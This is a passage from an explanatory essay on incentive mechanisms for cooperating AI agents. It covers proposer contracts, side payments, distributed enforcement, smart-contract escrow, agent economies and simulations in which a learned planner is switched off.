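1. A contract only moves points between agents, so whatever they sign, their payoffs can't total more than *V*\*.
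2. Each of the other agents will sign only if it expects at least *V*ᵢ. The proposer can therefore get at most *V*\* − Σ*V*ᵢ, where the sum covers all the other agents. In the example, this is −2 − (−2) = 0.
3. The proposer can write a contract that achieves *V*\*. The contract specifies the jointly optimal moves and fines any agent that departs from them more than it could gain by doing so.
4. The proposer adds signing payments that bring each of the others down to *V*ᵢ. In the example, the other agent would get −1 from cooperation and −2 from a veto, so it pays 1.
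5. An agent that gains exactly nothing might still refuse. But the proposer could then reduce the signing payment very slightly, and the agent would strictly prefer to sign. In any outcome with welfare below *V*\*, the proposer would be getting less than it could secure in this way, so that outcome can't be an equilibrium.

This result is stronger than showing that cooperation is possible. The proposer, though entirely selfish, picks the outcome with the highest total payoff because it receives the whole surplus.

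### The proposer takes the gain

In the example, the contract raises welfare from −4 to −2. The proposer rises from −2 to 0, and the other agent stays at −2, its outside option. In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the earlier sections, the signing payment would be 2 points and the agents would end up with 5 and 1. A planner that assigned the whole surplus to one agent would produce the same split.

The right to propose becomes more valuable as the group grows. If ten agents would each gain 1 point from cooperation, nine of them give their point to the proposer, which ends up 10 points better off. The others can veto the contract but can't make a counteroffer, and a veto only returns them to where they started.

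Someone also has to decide which agent becomes the proposer. Suppose the system's designer auctions the role to the two agents in the example. The proposer gets 0 and the other agent gets −2, so each would bid up to 2 points. If competition drives the price that high, both agents end up with −2 and the designer collects the entire gain from cooperation without setting a fine or judging a move.

Christoffersen and colleagues reply that a designer who cares about fairness can limit the transfers, though this may lower welfare. In their example, suppose no agent may pay more than 1.5 points in total. Defecting against a cooperator saves an agent 1 point, so the agent must pay at least 1 point more after defecting than after cooperating. The proposer can then collect at most 0.5 points when both cooperate, and the agents get about −0.5 and −1.5 instead of 0 and −2. A cap just above 1 gives them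 nearly equal payoffs. If the cap is below 1, no contract can make mutual cooperation an equilibrium, and welfare is lower than under the unequal contract.

A suitable cap depends on the game. If one agent can spend 3 points to create a benefit of 10 for another, a cap of 2 prevents the second agent from repaying the first in full, and they lose a net gain of 7. To choose the cap well, the designer needs much of the same knowledge a planner would need, and the choice gives the designer influence over how the agents split the gain.

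With three or more agents, the veto also discourages free-riding. Suppose each of three agents can give up 3 points to contribute to a shared project, and each contribution gives all three agents 2 points. Nobody contributes without a contract, because a lone contributor would lose 1 point. If all three contribute, each gains 3 points. Without the veto, one agent could stay out while the other two sign their own contract. Those two would gain 1 point each and the agent that stayed out would gain 4, so total welfare would be 6 instead of 9.

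The rule that one veto cancels the whole contract prevents this, because an agent that refuses gets 0. *Confining the Coase Theorem*, by Paltseva and Ellingsen, studies how agents negotiate contracts under different rules. The Coase theorem is the idea that people who can bargain freely will agree on an efficient outcome. With two players, negotiated contracts are efficient in all the equilibria the paper considers. With more than two players and voluntary participation, all of these equilibria are inefficient in some situations. Preventing a smaller group from signing after a veto therefore matters a great deal, and somebody outside the contract has to enforce that ban.

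### What changes when several agents can make offers

Christoffersen and colleagues show, with an example in their appendix, that the optimality result can fail when more than one agent can propose. Giving every agent the right to propose, which seems like an easy way to limit the proposer's advantage, could therefore lose the guarantee of an optimal outcome.

Suppose two agents each submit a contract, and it takes effect only if the two submissions match. If each expects the other to submit a blank page, neither gains by submitting anything else. They sign nothing and both defect, even though a contract that would help both was available. This can't happen with a single proposer, because that agent can always make a better offer.

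*Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (Jackson and Wilkie, 2000) identifies a problem besides badly matched offers. In its model, before the game starts, all players simultaneously announce binding promises to pay one another, depending on what everyone does. Nobody's consent is needed. The paper and the 2005 journal article both conclude that the outcome isn't always efficient, even if everyone knows all the payoffs and contracting costs nothing.

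In one of their examples, two players can each contribute to a public good. Each gets 2 points if both contribute and 0 if neither does. If only one contributes, that player gets −1 and the other gets 4. If each promises to pay the other 2 points for contributing, both contributing becomes an equilibrium in which each gets 2 points.

But the row player can do better by changing its promise. Suppose it instead offers the column player 1.1 points for every contribution *either* of them makes, while the column player still promises 2 points. The table shows the resulting payoffs, with the row player's first.

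| | Column contributes | Column doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Row contributes | 1.8, 2.2 | −0.1, 3.1 |
| Row doesn't | 2.9, 0.1 | 0, 0 |

Because the row player has promised to pay whenever it contributes, it now does better by not contributing, whatever the column player does. Its refusal to contribute is therefore credible, and the column player contributes to get 0.1 rather than 0. The row player gets 2.9 instead of 2, while welfare falls from 4 to 3.

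Jackson and Wilkie use this kind of manipulation to work out which outcomes can be part of an equilibrium, focusing on equilibria in which players don't randomise their promises. A player's solo payoff is the most it could secure if it were the only one making promises. With two players, an outcome can be part of such an equilibrium only if each player gets at least its solo payoff. The solo payoff here is 3 for each player, so together they would need 6 points, but the game offers at most 4. Mutual contribution therefore can't be part of such an equilibrium, whatever the players promise.

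The Prisoner's Dilemma from the earlier sections, with 3 points each for mutual cooperation, passes the test. The solo payoffs are again 3 each, but the players now have 6 points to share. Jackson and Wilkie use this game to show that two dilemmas with the same dominant moves can have different answers. For this game they show only that some equilibrium is efficient, whereas the theorem for a single proposer covers every equilibrium.

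Side payments can also lead to inefficiency in a game that had no dilemma without them. In another of their examples, the game has an efficient equilibrium worth 2 points to each player, and two other equilibria in which one player gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Each player can use promises to push the game towards the equilibrium it prefers. The efficient equilibrium doesn't survive, and the players randomise over which promises to make.

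A third player changes the result. Suppose a player promises to pay each of the other two a large sum *M* if it ever defects. If there were only one other player, that player could cancel the promise by offering to pay *M* back. With two others, either would have to pay back 2*M* to cancel the promises but would receive only *M*, so the commitment holds. Jackson and Wilkie prove that with three or more players, any outcome that leaves nobody worse off than some equilibrium of the original game can be part of an equilibrium when players can make such promises.

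The third player doesn't need any moves or stake in the game. Two players can add a bystander to hold their deposits, which makes cooperation possible in games where promises between the two alone fail. This is an argument for using an intermediary even when all promises are binding. Jackson and Wilkie note that the advantage shrinks if groups of players can coordinate, because everyone except the player making a commitment could act together to undo it.

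Paltseva and Ellingsen find that having more players can make outcomes worse, while Jackson and Wilkie find that it can improve them. Both results can hold because the models have different rules. In Paltseva and Ellingsen's model, an agent can stay out of a negotiation and still benefit from what the others agree. In Jackson and Wilkie's model, nobody can refuse a promise, and each player can commit itself to a course of action by making promises to everyone else.

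### Rules for making offers

Even after two agents sign a good contract, one of them may gain by making a further promise that undoes part of it. Jackson and Wilkie suggest that agents could prevent this by including a clause that bans any other contract between them. The clause is only useful if someone can detect a forbidden contract. For software agents, this could mean a registry that records every contract and executes only those that don't conflict. Whoever runs the registry can then block agreements between agents.

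In *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments*, Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) change the process so that agents pledge transfers in small, capped amounts over several rounds, continuing only if everyone agrees. This prevents an agent from reshaping the whole game with one large promise before the others can stop the process.

They prove that this procedure can achieve any division of the highest possible welfare that makes every agent strictly better off than a given equilibrium of the original game, provided that equilibrium satisfies a technical condition. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with 1 point each for mutual defection, the agents could end up with 3 and 3, or with 4.9 and 1.1. The procedure thus recovers the efficiency that Jackson and Wilkie found could disappear. It doesn't reserve the gain for one proposer, but it doesn't guarantee an equal split either. Somebody also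 has to set the cap, run the rounds and stop agents from making larger promises elsewhere.

### What a contract cannot mention

The theorem on formal contracts assumes that a contract can depend on everything that matters. *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* (Huang, Tharas and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. For example, agents might fish in a shared pond where the fish multiply quickly in some months and slowly in others. If their contract can't refer to the growth rate, it has to set the same quota every month, and any quota will be too strict in the fast months or too loose in the slow ones.

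Huang and colleagues group together the states of the world that a contract can't tell apart, and call each group a cell. A cell is incontractible if no single combination of moves is best in every state it contains. They measure the resulting loss as the cooperation gap:

Δ(*M*) = E[*W*\*(ω) − *W*(*M*, ω)]

Here *M* is the mechanism, which can include fines, bonuses and restrictions, and ω is the state of the world. *W*\*(ω) is the highest possible welfare in that state, and *W*(*M*, ω) is the welfare of the best equilibrium among selfish agents. E is the average over states, weighted by how likely they are.

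Their theorem is that the average welfare loss Δ(*M*) is positive for every mechanism that can't distinguish the states within a cell, given a condition they call strict incontractibility. The condition is that under each such mechanism, some states with positive probability have no equilibrium that reaches the highest welfare. The best equilibrium falls short of the optimum in those states and can't exceed it in the others, so the average loss is positive. A corollary is that no choice among these mechanisms can make the loss arbitrarily small.

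The theorem's condition comes close to assuming the conclusion, so the theorem is only as relevant as the condition is realistic. Huang and colleagues argue that the condition often holds, because agents can't foresee every contingency and many terms are too costly to enforce. They also state that it fails if contracts are complete, or if a mechanism can pay unlimited amounts for the right outcome. The result is thus compatible with the theorem on formal contracts, which assumes full observation and a rich set of contracts. In the abstract for ICML, a machine-learning conference, they claim that no "common" mechanism can remove the loss, while the May 2026 version has "realistic" instead of "common".

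Hidden effort is a simple case. Suppose two agents already cooperate because of a contract, and each gets 3 points. Each can then make an extra effort that lowers its own payoff by 2 points and raises the other's by 3. If both make the effort, they get 4 points each. But if the contract can reward only cooperation, and not the extra effort, neither agent gives up the 2 points, and total welfare stays at 6 instead of 8.

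Huang and colleagues propose to close the gap by changing the agents, which avoids the need for a contract that depends on observing what they do. A prosocial agent maximises its own payoff plus λ times welfare, where λ measures how much it cares about the group. In the effort example, making the effort costs the agent 2 points but raises welfare by 1, so the agent will make it if λ is above 2.

This puts the objective inside the agents, so their owners have the power to set it. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that selfish agents can exploit an agent whose owner gives it a high λ. They suggest that agents could inspect one another's source code, and they call for ways to certify that an agent is prosocial. The owners would then have to trust the certifier, which could certify a selfish agent or reject a prosocial one.

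Agents can also contract on rewards, so that nobody has to judge moves or effort. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) study agents that commit before play to give one another fixed proportions of whatever they earn. Suppose each agent in a Prisoner's Dilemma gives the other a share *s* of its reward, and mutual cooperation earns each 3 points. An agent that defects against a cooperator keeps 4(1 − *s*) points, which is less than 3 if *s* is above one quarter. Against a defector, cooperating earns 4*s* and defecting earns 1, so the threshold is again one quarter.

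Sharing can also solve the hidden effort problem. If both agents give away half of their rewards, an agent that makes the effort loses 1 point but receives 1.5 points from its partner, so it makes the effort. But Willis and colleagues find that in some games with many participants, the agents have to share almost everything they earn. Sharing also depends on an accurate record of each agent's reward, because an agent can keep any earnings it manages to hide or move to another account.

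### The enforcer that every model assumes

None of these papers explains what makes the payments happen. Jackson and Wilkie mention reputation, a bond held by a third party and the courts, but they assume that promises are binding and that a court could observe the players' actions. Willis and colleagues don't specify an enforcement method, but they note that reputation isn't always enough and that agents will sometimes need something more concrete. Christoffersen and colleagues build enforcement into the environment.

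In theory, a larger fine can make up for an unreliable enforcer. In the example by Christoffersen and colleagues, defecting gains an agent 1 point, so the fine has to exceed 10 points if the enforcer catches only one defection in ten.

But larger fines also give a dishonest enforcer more power over honest agents. It can threaten to report a cooperator as a defector, and the agent would pay up to almost the full fine to prevent this. With a fine of 10 points, the enforcer could demand far more than the 1 point that an equal contract is worth to each agent. The proof excludes such threats by assuming that the enforcer reports truthfully and has no interests of its own.

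An agent that expects these demands will account for them before it signs. If it expects to lose half a point to the enforcer, it will veto any contract with a signing payment above half a point, so the proposer has to reduce the payment from 1 point to 0.5. The enforcer gets part of the gain that the proposer would otherwise have taken, although the enforcer never proposed a rule and neither agent agreed to pay it.

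## Designs that divide the incentive layer among several parties

Agents that don't trust a single operator could split the work of running their shared rules. Several designs do this, but each divides only some of the five powers among several parties.

| Design | What it spreads | What stays in one place |
|---|---|---|
| Agents calculate the outcome and check one another | Judging facts | A trusted bank imposes penalties, and a designer sets the objective and the rules |
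| Players talk among themselves instead of using a mediator | The mediator's calculations | Somebody controls admission, which limits how many colluders get in |
| A program holds a deposit and pays it out | Executing payments | One evaluator judges the work, and the program's author sets the rules |
| Separate branches legislate, execute and judge | Proposing rules, judging facts and executing payments | Every branch runs on the same infrastructure |
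| Agents trade in a designed market | Agreeing on terms | Somebody regulates the exchange between agent currency and ordinary money |

### Making honest computation pay

In ordinary mechanism design, agents report private information to a trusted centre, which calculates the outcome and the payments. Distributed mechanism design hands that calculation to the agents, which gives them two new ways to cheat. An agent can alter messages it passes on for others, or deliberately miscalculate its share. Shneidman and Parkes (2004), in *Specification Faithfulness in Networks with Rational Nodes*, call an implementation faithful if no agent can gain by departing from the protocol in what it reports, forwards or computes, as long as the others follow it.

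Internet routing is one example. Separate networks carry one another's traffic, and each knows only its own cost of carrying a packet. Packets from X to Z should go through D and C, which cost 1 each, rather than through A, which costs 5. But if senders paid each network whatever cost it declared, C could declare 3.9 and still keep the traffic, because the route through D and C would total 4.9.

The payment rule that Shneidman and Parkes adopt removes this temptation by paying C its declared cost plus the saving it makes possible. If C declares its true cost of 1, it gets 1 + (5 − 2) = 4. If it declares 3, the route appears to cost 4, so C gets 3 + (5 − 4), again 4. If it declares more than 4, it loses the traffic.

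This works if someone trustworthy does the calculations. Here the networks do them by exchanging messages with their neighbours, so X could alter its own table to lower the price it owes C. Shneidman and Parkes therefore have all of a network's neighbours check it.

1. When a network receives an update about routes or prices, it forwards a copy to all its neighbours.
2. Each neighbour repeats the calculation that the network is supposed to do.
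3. Once the messages stop, a trusted bank asks the network and its checkers for a short digital fingerprint of their tables.
4. If the fingerprints differ, the bank makes everyone start the phase again. If they match, traffic can flow.
5. The bank later fines any network that misreports what it owes, by slightly more than the network stood to gain.

At least one of a network's checkers can always detect the change. The checkers also have no reason to help the network cheat, because they don't profit from a neighbour's false table and a mismatch delays everyone.

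The proof assumes that nobody colludes. If a network and all its neighbours agreed on the same false table, the fingerprints would match and the bank would not detect the lie. The proof also assumes that every network strongly prefers that the process finish. A malicious network could force endless restarts by submitting one wrong table after another, so any participant can become a single point of failure. Shneidman and Parkes add that the system might mistake a crash for cheating and punish it.

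The bank does much less than a planner, since it never calculates a route or a price. But it still compares the tables, decides whether the process may continue and collects the fines. Shneidman and Parkes's protocol therefore moves most of the judging to the agents but leaves the power over payments with the bank. They leave the design of a distributed bank as an open problem.

### Replacing a mediator with a conversation

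Some mediators collect private information from the players and use it to calculate advice for each one. Unlike the mediator in the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, they don't make the players' moves. Cryptographers and economists have studied when players could get the same result by talking among themselves.

The basic tool is secret sharing. Suppose a secret number is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis. If two players each know one point on the line, neither can tell where it crosses, but together they can draw the line and read off the secret. More complicated curves need more points, so a designer can choose how many players have to cooperate. Players can also split their private data into pieces like these points and calculate with the pieces, so that they learn the result without seeing one another's data.

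Selfish players may not want to finish the exchange, because a player that collects everyone else's points and withholds its own could learn the secret alone. *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory* (Abraham, Dolev and colleagues, 2006) presents a protocol that prevents this by including rounds that don't reveal the secret. In each round, the points encode the real secret with probability α, and otherwise they encode zero, which everyone knows is not the secret. Players find out which kind of round it was only after exchanging points, and if anyone withholds theirs, the others permanently stop exchanging points.

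Suppose a player's payoff is 3 if everyone learns the secret, 4 if it alone does and 1 if nobody does. A silent player gets 4 with probability α and 1 otherwise, so its average payoff is 4α + (1 − α), which is less than 3 if α is below two thirds. If α is one half, silence yields 2.5 on average, and honest players need an average of two rounds. In the simple version a mediator hands out the points, but Abraham and colleagues show that the players can generate them jointly.

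How much cheating the conversation can tolerate depends on the tools available. Let *n* be the number of players, *k* the largest group of selfish players that may collude, and *t* the number of players whose goals are unknown and who may simply want to disrupt the process. *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (Abraham, Dolev and Halpern, 2007) sets out the conditions below. The last column gives the fewest players needed to tolerate one selfish player and one whose goals are unknown.

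| Condition | What the players need besides private channels | Fewest players if *k* = *t* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| *n* > 3*k* + 3*t* | Nothing | 7 |
| *n* > 2*k* + 3*t* | A way to punish deviators, and knowledge of one another's payoffs | 6 |
| *n* > 2*k* + 2*t* | A broadcast channel, and tolerance for a small error | 5 |
| *n* > *k* + 3*t* | Cryptography, and tolerance for a small error | 5 |
| *n* > *k* + *t* | Cryptography, a public-key infrastructure, and tolerance for a small error | 3 |

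A small error means a player might gain a tiny amount by deviating. The first four conditions are tight in the sense that if one fails, players with those tools can't replace the mediator in at least one game, though they may still be able to in others.

These figures also assume that messages arrive in fixed rounds. Without fixed rounds, a player that hasn't replied may be cheating or may have a slow connection, and the others can't tell which. This raises the requirement from *n* > 3*k* to *n* > 4*k* if collusion is the only threat, according to *Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* (2023). If some players also have unknown goals, *Lower Bounds on Implementing Mediators in Asynchronous Systems* gives the condition as *n* > 4(*k* + *t*). Ten agents could tolerate three colluders with fixed rounds but only two without them. Halpern (2021), in *Distributed Computing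 Meets Game Theory*, considers markets and the internet to lack fixed rounds, so the stricter condition probably applies to agents that trade online. Blockchains fall between the two cases because they assume an upper limit on delays.

All of these conditions depend on counting players correctly, so controlling admission is critical. If one company enters four of the ten agents under different names, it has a coalition of four, and a guarantee against three colluders doesn't cover it. The design in the last row of the table needs the fewest players, but it depends on a public-key infrastructure, a service that vouches for which cryptographic key belongs to whom. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that this shifts trust from the mediator to the service, but they think people may find the service easier to trust. That seems reasonable, since the service doesn't need to see the players' private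 data or calculate the result.

Agents could exchange messages to calculate payments jointly while keeping their earnings private. This would let them check a planner that pays each agent the sum of the others' rewards. However, they could still misreport their earnings, and something would still have to transfer the money.

### Smart contracts and facts from outside

Smart contracts are good at moving money. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together, and it carries out a transaction automatically when it receives a particular message. *Governance and Management of Autonomous Organizations* (Ferreira and Li, 2024) repeats the common comparison with a vending machine, which releases a drink once somebody inserts coins. The paper points out that smart contracts can fully automate only what happens on the blockchain itself. Facts from anywhere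 else have to come through an oracle, a person or service that reports them to the program.

*ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for the Ethereum blockchain, describes a contract for jobs between agents that involves a client, a provider and an evaluator. Suppose a shop's agent, as the client, hires a courier's agent, as the provider, to deliver a laptop for 100 tokens.

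1. The shop's agent opens the job, and can still cancel it at this stage.
2. It deposits the 100 tokens in escrow, meaning that the program holds them and neither side can spend them.
3. The courier delivers the parcel, and its agent submits a signed receipt.
4. If the evaluator marks the job as complete, the program pays the courier. If the evaluator rejects the work or the deadline passes, the shop gets its tokens back.

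Suppose the customer says that the box was empty, and the courier says that it delivered the box exactly as it received it. The program holds 100 tokens and a receipt, and neither shows what was in the box. The evaluator settles the dispute, because only it can mark the job as complete. If it rejects the job, it can attach a reason for later auditors, but the courier still doesn't get paid.

A dishonest shop gains 100 tokens from a rejection, so it could offer the evaluator any bribe below that. It may not even need a bribe, because if the evaluator goes offline until the deadline, the shop gets a refund and the courier has worked for nothing. The contract could instead pay the courier at the deadline, but then the shop would bear the risk. Whoever writes the contract decides which side loses money when the evaluator fails.

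The power to judge can be split among several parties. In the online discussion of *ERC-8183*, a developer promoting an add-on objects that a rejection is final even if the evaluator is malicious, and suggests letting two out of three reviewers settle disputes. Another contributor suggests drawing evaluators at random from those who have put down a deposit, with better odds for larger deposits. The client then couldn't pick a friendly evaluator, and a bad evaluator could lose its deposit.

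Combining the two ideas helps only against a party with a minority of the deposits. If a party holds a share *s* of all deposits and each seat on the panel is a separate draw, it gets at least two of the three seats with probability 3*s*² − 2*s*³. With 30% of the deposits, it controls about 22% of panels, compared with 30% of cases with a single judge. With 60%, it controls about 65% of panels, slightly more than the 60% of cases it would control with a single judge.

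The power to propose rules belongs to whoever wrote the program, and sometimes to whoever can change it. Developers often keep a way to replace the code after launch, because otherwise a bug could lock up deposits forever. But someone who can replace the code can also redirect the 100 tokens to themselves, which gives them more power than the evaluator. A mandatory delay before each upgrade would give agents time to notice the change and withdraw, but it would also delay urgent repairs.

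### Separate branches for an economy of agents

*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) proposes institutions that separate power into three branches. The separation is meant to remedy the "logic monopoly", in which the same agent plans a task, carries it out and evaluates the result.

The legislative branch defines the task and its limits in smart contracts that nobody can alter. The execution branch does the work inside trusted execution environments, which are sealed areas of a processor that can prove which program they ran. The adjudication branch checks the output before anyone releases it or takes an irreversible step. It can pass disputes to a judicial DAO (decentralised autonomous organisation), a group that governs itself largely through votes and smart contracts.

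This would stop agents from judging their own work. However, all three branches depend on the same type of secure hardware and on one blockchain, NetX. Deposits and penalties use that blockchain's token, and a NetX DAO helps govern the widest tier of the economy. A flaw in either the hardware or the blockchain could therefore affect every branch at once, which is the common mode failure that Buterin warned about. Ruan, who is at the NetX Foundation, illustrates the design with a worked example of cross-border financial settlement, not a running system. Ruan also concedes that more theory is needed to explain when participants should accept a DAO's decisions as legitimate.

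The follow-up paper on AgentCity by Ruan and Zhang is more specific about who controls what. The agents rank competing proposals for dividing up the work, and each agent has one vote. Humans set the minimum deposits, the fees, the voting thresholds and the speed at which reputations change. The agents thus decide what work gets done, but they don't set the rules for evaluating agents. Clerks provided by the system coordinate the debate, supply the evidence and turn the winning proposal into code. Agents can't elect these clerks, and Ruan and Zhang assume that the clerks are trustworthy.

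The human share of the power matters because the treasury would run a deficit under the default settings, taking in about $51,000 a month and paying out $98,700. Somebody would have to raise fees or cut payments, and Ruan and Zhang give that decision to the humans.

To deter corruption, AgentCity requires each adjudicator on its panel of at least five humans to put down a deposit. Ruan and Zhang calculate that bribing enough of them would cost 67 to 80% of the task's value, and conclude that bribery would be irrational. This is true only if the briber can capture less than that. Someone who could steal the full value would still come out ahead by 20 to 33% of it. With five adjudicators, a briber has to bribe four, so deterring theft of the full value would require each deposit to exceed 25% of the task's value instead of the proposed 20%.

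In their April 2026 paper, Ruan and Zhang planned an experiment with 50 to 1,000 agents that adds deliberation, binding contracts and economic incentives in steps. The paper has no results, so the case for AgentCity still rests on its design.

### Markets that somebody can steer

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, leave more of the decisions to trade. They expect AI agents to form a "sandbox economy", a set of linked digital markets, and ask how people could steer it towards goals they care about. In one example, two personal assistants want the same accommodation for their users. The assistants can settle this without a planner deciding whose holiday is more important. One gives way, and the other pays it in an agent currency, which the first can spend on a request its user cares about more.

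Tomašev and colleagues consider steering agents through the design of the market, using auctions to allocate resources fairly and "mission economies" to direct agents towards a collective goal. Somebody still has to choose that goal, so a market doesn't eliminate the power to set the objective.

They pay most attention to permeability, meaning how far events in the agent economy can affect the human one and vice versa. Automated trading is thought to have set off the 2010 flash crash, a sudden market collapse. A separate currency could help contain a similar crash among AI agents. But the agents would still need ordinary money to buy things outside their own markets, and whoever regulated the exchange between the two currencies would hold much of the power over payments.

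No single actor controls overall permeability. Each company can connect its own agents to the wider economy, so limiting the total requires many companies to restrict their connections together. This makes the boundary hard for one party to capture, but also hard to steer. The agents' owners face a social dilemma of their own, and Tomašev and colleagues think the likely result is a highly permeable economy that nobody planned.

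A market may concentrate gains even if its rules are the same for everyone. Tomašev and colleagues cite early evidence that more capable assistants negotiate better deals for their users. Small advantages could add up if assistants negotiate constantly.

### Why self-government may need a permanent manager

Several of these designs fall back on an outsider, such as the bank or the human adjudicators. In the June 2026 version of Ferreira and Li's model, an organisation has no such outsider, so its members have to enforce their own rules. The model's most efficient arrangement gives one member permanent power and a higher payoff.

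The earlier two-agent team, in which working costs a member 6 points and adds 10 to output, fits their assumptions. If output is split equally and both members work, each ends up with 4 points, but each would be 1 point better off not working. The model also lets members overwork, which in this example costs 12 points and adds 14 to output.

Each member can threaten to leave for good if the other shirks. A member that shirks gains 1 point now but would lose 4 points in every later period, so the threat works if members are patient enough to value a point in the next period at 0.2 points or more today. If they value it at only 0.15, both shirk and get nothing.

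Ferreira and Li define a "whip" as the power to give another member instructions, observe its effort and punish it immediately. The punishment is harsh enough to make a subordinate obey. But nobody can whip the manager, who still loses 1 point by working. The manager will work only if its future in the organisation is valuable enough to protect, which in this example requires an average of about 5.7 points per period. Equal cooperation would give it only 4, but if the subordinate overworks, the manager gets 6 and the subordinate gets 0.

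Having the two members take turns holding the power to punish doesn't solve this. Each would work during its turn as manager only if it expected about 5.7 points per period. Together they would need 11.3, but the organisation can produce at most 8, so at least one would shirk when in charge. Giving both members the power to punish fails too, because neither would use it knowing the other would strike back at once. Threatening to take the power away from a lazy manager adds nothing, because the subordinate can already end the manager's position by leaving.

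The best solution is to let one member control the incentives permanently. In one version, both members work at first, and from some later point the subordinate has to overwork permanently. Ferreira and Li call this manager a "populist dictator". Averaged over all periods, with later ones discounted, the manager gets 4.25 points and the subordinate 3.5. The subordinate would get nothing without a manager. It also benefits from the manager's job security, because a manager with more to lose has more reason to work when the subordinate can leave.

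The result depends on how patient the members are. In the example, a point in the next period must be worth between about 0.14 and 0.2 points today. Below that range no arrangement helps, and above it the threat of leaving is enough by itself. Agents that expect to deal with one another thousands of times may be patient enough to do without a manager, but agents created for a single task may not be.

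The equal split of output matters even more. In an extension, Ferreira and Li let the members agree on unequal shares in advance. In the example, the organisation could give whoever is manager 65% of the output. A manager that works then gets back 6.5 of the 10 points it adds, more than the 6 it loses by working, and the subordinate still gains 1 point. The members can swap roles and shares every period, so they average 4 points each and nobody is permanently in charge.

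Ferreira and Li show that adjustable shares can achieve full efficiency, however impatient the members are, if work produces at least 1.5 times what it costs. The assumptions behind their main results already imply that it does, so adjustable shares would make a permanent manager unnecessary in every case those results cover. They describe one of these assumptions as a simplification, though. When work produces less than 1.5 times its cost, a permanent manager can achieve full efficiency in some cases where shared power can't, and the reverse never happens.

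The model also assumes that software can assign the whip but can't detect shirking in time to punish it. If a smart contract could measure effort directly and withhold payment, the organisation wouldn't need a manager. The argument for a manager is therefore strongest when only another member can quickly judge the quality of the work.

Finally, the members could give the whip to an honest outsider who does none of the work and takes none of the output. Both members would then work, no matter how impatient they were, and neither would have power over the other. Ferreira and Li conclude that an organisation whose members aren't patient enough can't be self-governing, decentralised and efficient all at once. AgentCity gives up some self-government by appointing human adjudicators. But outsiders can be corrupt, incompetent or expensive. In the example with equal shares, an outsider who wastes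 more than 1.25% of the output on average leaves the members with less in total than a permanent manager would.

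## Simulations of planners, gifts and contracts

Proving that cooperation is an equilibrium doesn't guarantee that agents learning by trial and error will reach it. Researchers can test this in simulations by training similar agents with a planner, gifts or contracts. They can also remove a planner after the agents have come to rely on it.

### A planner that learns what to pay

In 2018, Baumann and colleagues removed the planner in experiments that are tiny by current standards. Each agent has one adjustable number, which sets its probability of cooperating, and the planner is a single-layer neural network. The planner takes both agents' moves as input and can raise or lower each agent's reward by up to 3 points.

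The planner looks one learning step ahead. If the agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperate with probabilities *q*₁ and *q*₂, welfare is 2 + 2*q*₁ + 2*q*₂. An agent that cooperates 10 percentage points more often raises welfare by 0.2 points but loses 0.1 points itself, so it learns to cooperate less unless it receives a bonus of more than 1 point for cooperating.

Nobody tells the planner about this 1-point threshold. It adjusts its payments by the rule

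Δθₚ = ηₚ Σᵢ ηᵢ (∇ₚ∇ᵢ*V*ᵢᵖ)ᵀ ∇ᵢ*V*

where θₚ stands for the planner's own parameters, ηₚ and ηᵢ are the step sizes of the planner and of agent *i*, *V*ᵢᵖ is the extra reward agent *i* can expect from the planner, and *V* is welfare. For each agent, the rule multiplies two effects. One is how much a change in the payments would shift the agent's next update, and the other is how much that shift would raise welfare. For a bonus on cooperation both are positive, so the planner raises the bonus.

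The planner's objective also includes a small cost for every payment, so it has a reason to limit them. Rewarding cooperation costs less than fining every defection while cooperation is rare, but fines cost less once cooperation is common because the planner seldom has to impose them. The planner learned to switch from bonuses to fines, and the amount it handed out per round fell towards zero. A version with ten agents also reached a high level of cooperation.

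### Switching the planner off

Baumann and colleagues switched the planner off after 4,000 one-round episodes and let the agents keep learning for another 4,000. They did this in three games that give each agent 3 points for mutual cooperation and 1 point for mutual defection. When only one agent cooperates, the defector gets 4 points and the cooperator 0 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, 3.5 and 2 in Chicken, and 2 and 0 in the Stag Hunt.

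The table gives the probability that both agents cooperate, averaged over ten runs. The second and third columns show how many points an agent gains by cooperating instead of defecting.

| Game | Gain if the other cooperates | Gain if the other defects | Never a planner | With the planner | After switching it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | −1 | −1 | 0.004% | 98.7% | 0.48% |
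| Chicken | −0.5 | +1 | 3.7% | 99.0% | 53.8% |
| Stag Hunt | +1 | −1 | 0.004% | 99.1% | 99.6% |

The payoffs explain all three results. In the Stag Hunt, cooperating earns more than defecting when the partner cooperates more than half the time. The agents start out cooperating 25% of the time, so without help they learn to defect. The planner raises their cooperation above 50%, and from there their own rewards keep them cooperating.

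The Prisoner's Dilemma has no such point, so the agents start to unlearn cooperation as soon as the fines stop. In Chicken, an agent whose partner almost always cooperates gains half a point by defecting. Once one agent defects regularly, the other gets 2 points by cooperating and only 1 by defecting, so the agents drift towards an outcome in which one exploits the other. The runs reached that outcome at very different speeds, with a standard deviation of 29.4 percentage points.

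A better planner wouldn't change this. These agents can't base their moves on earlier rounds, so in the Prisoner's Dilemma only the planner gives them a reason not to defect. A designer who knows the payoffs can therefore work out in advance whether the planner will ever be able to step down. Agents in a Stag Hunt could accept a planner for a fixed term, but agents in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma would be accepting a permanent one.

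The planner's spending is a poor guide to how much the agents depend on it. By the end of training in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the planner was paying out very little because the agents hardly ever defected, but the possibility of a fine still kept them cooperating.

The collapse also took time. After the switch-off, welfare in the Prisoner's Dilemma averaged 2.60, which means the two agents' probabilities of cooperating still added up to 0.30, compared with about 0.01 in runs that never had a planner. The agents had probably not finished unlearning cooperation, so a short outage might do much less harm than a permanent one. Baumann and colleagues report only the level after 4,000 episodes, so their figures don't show how quickly an outage would have to be repaired to preserve cooperation.

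### Less power and less information

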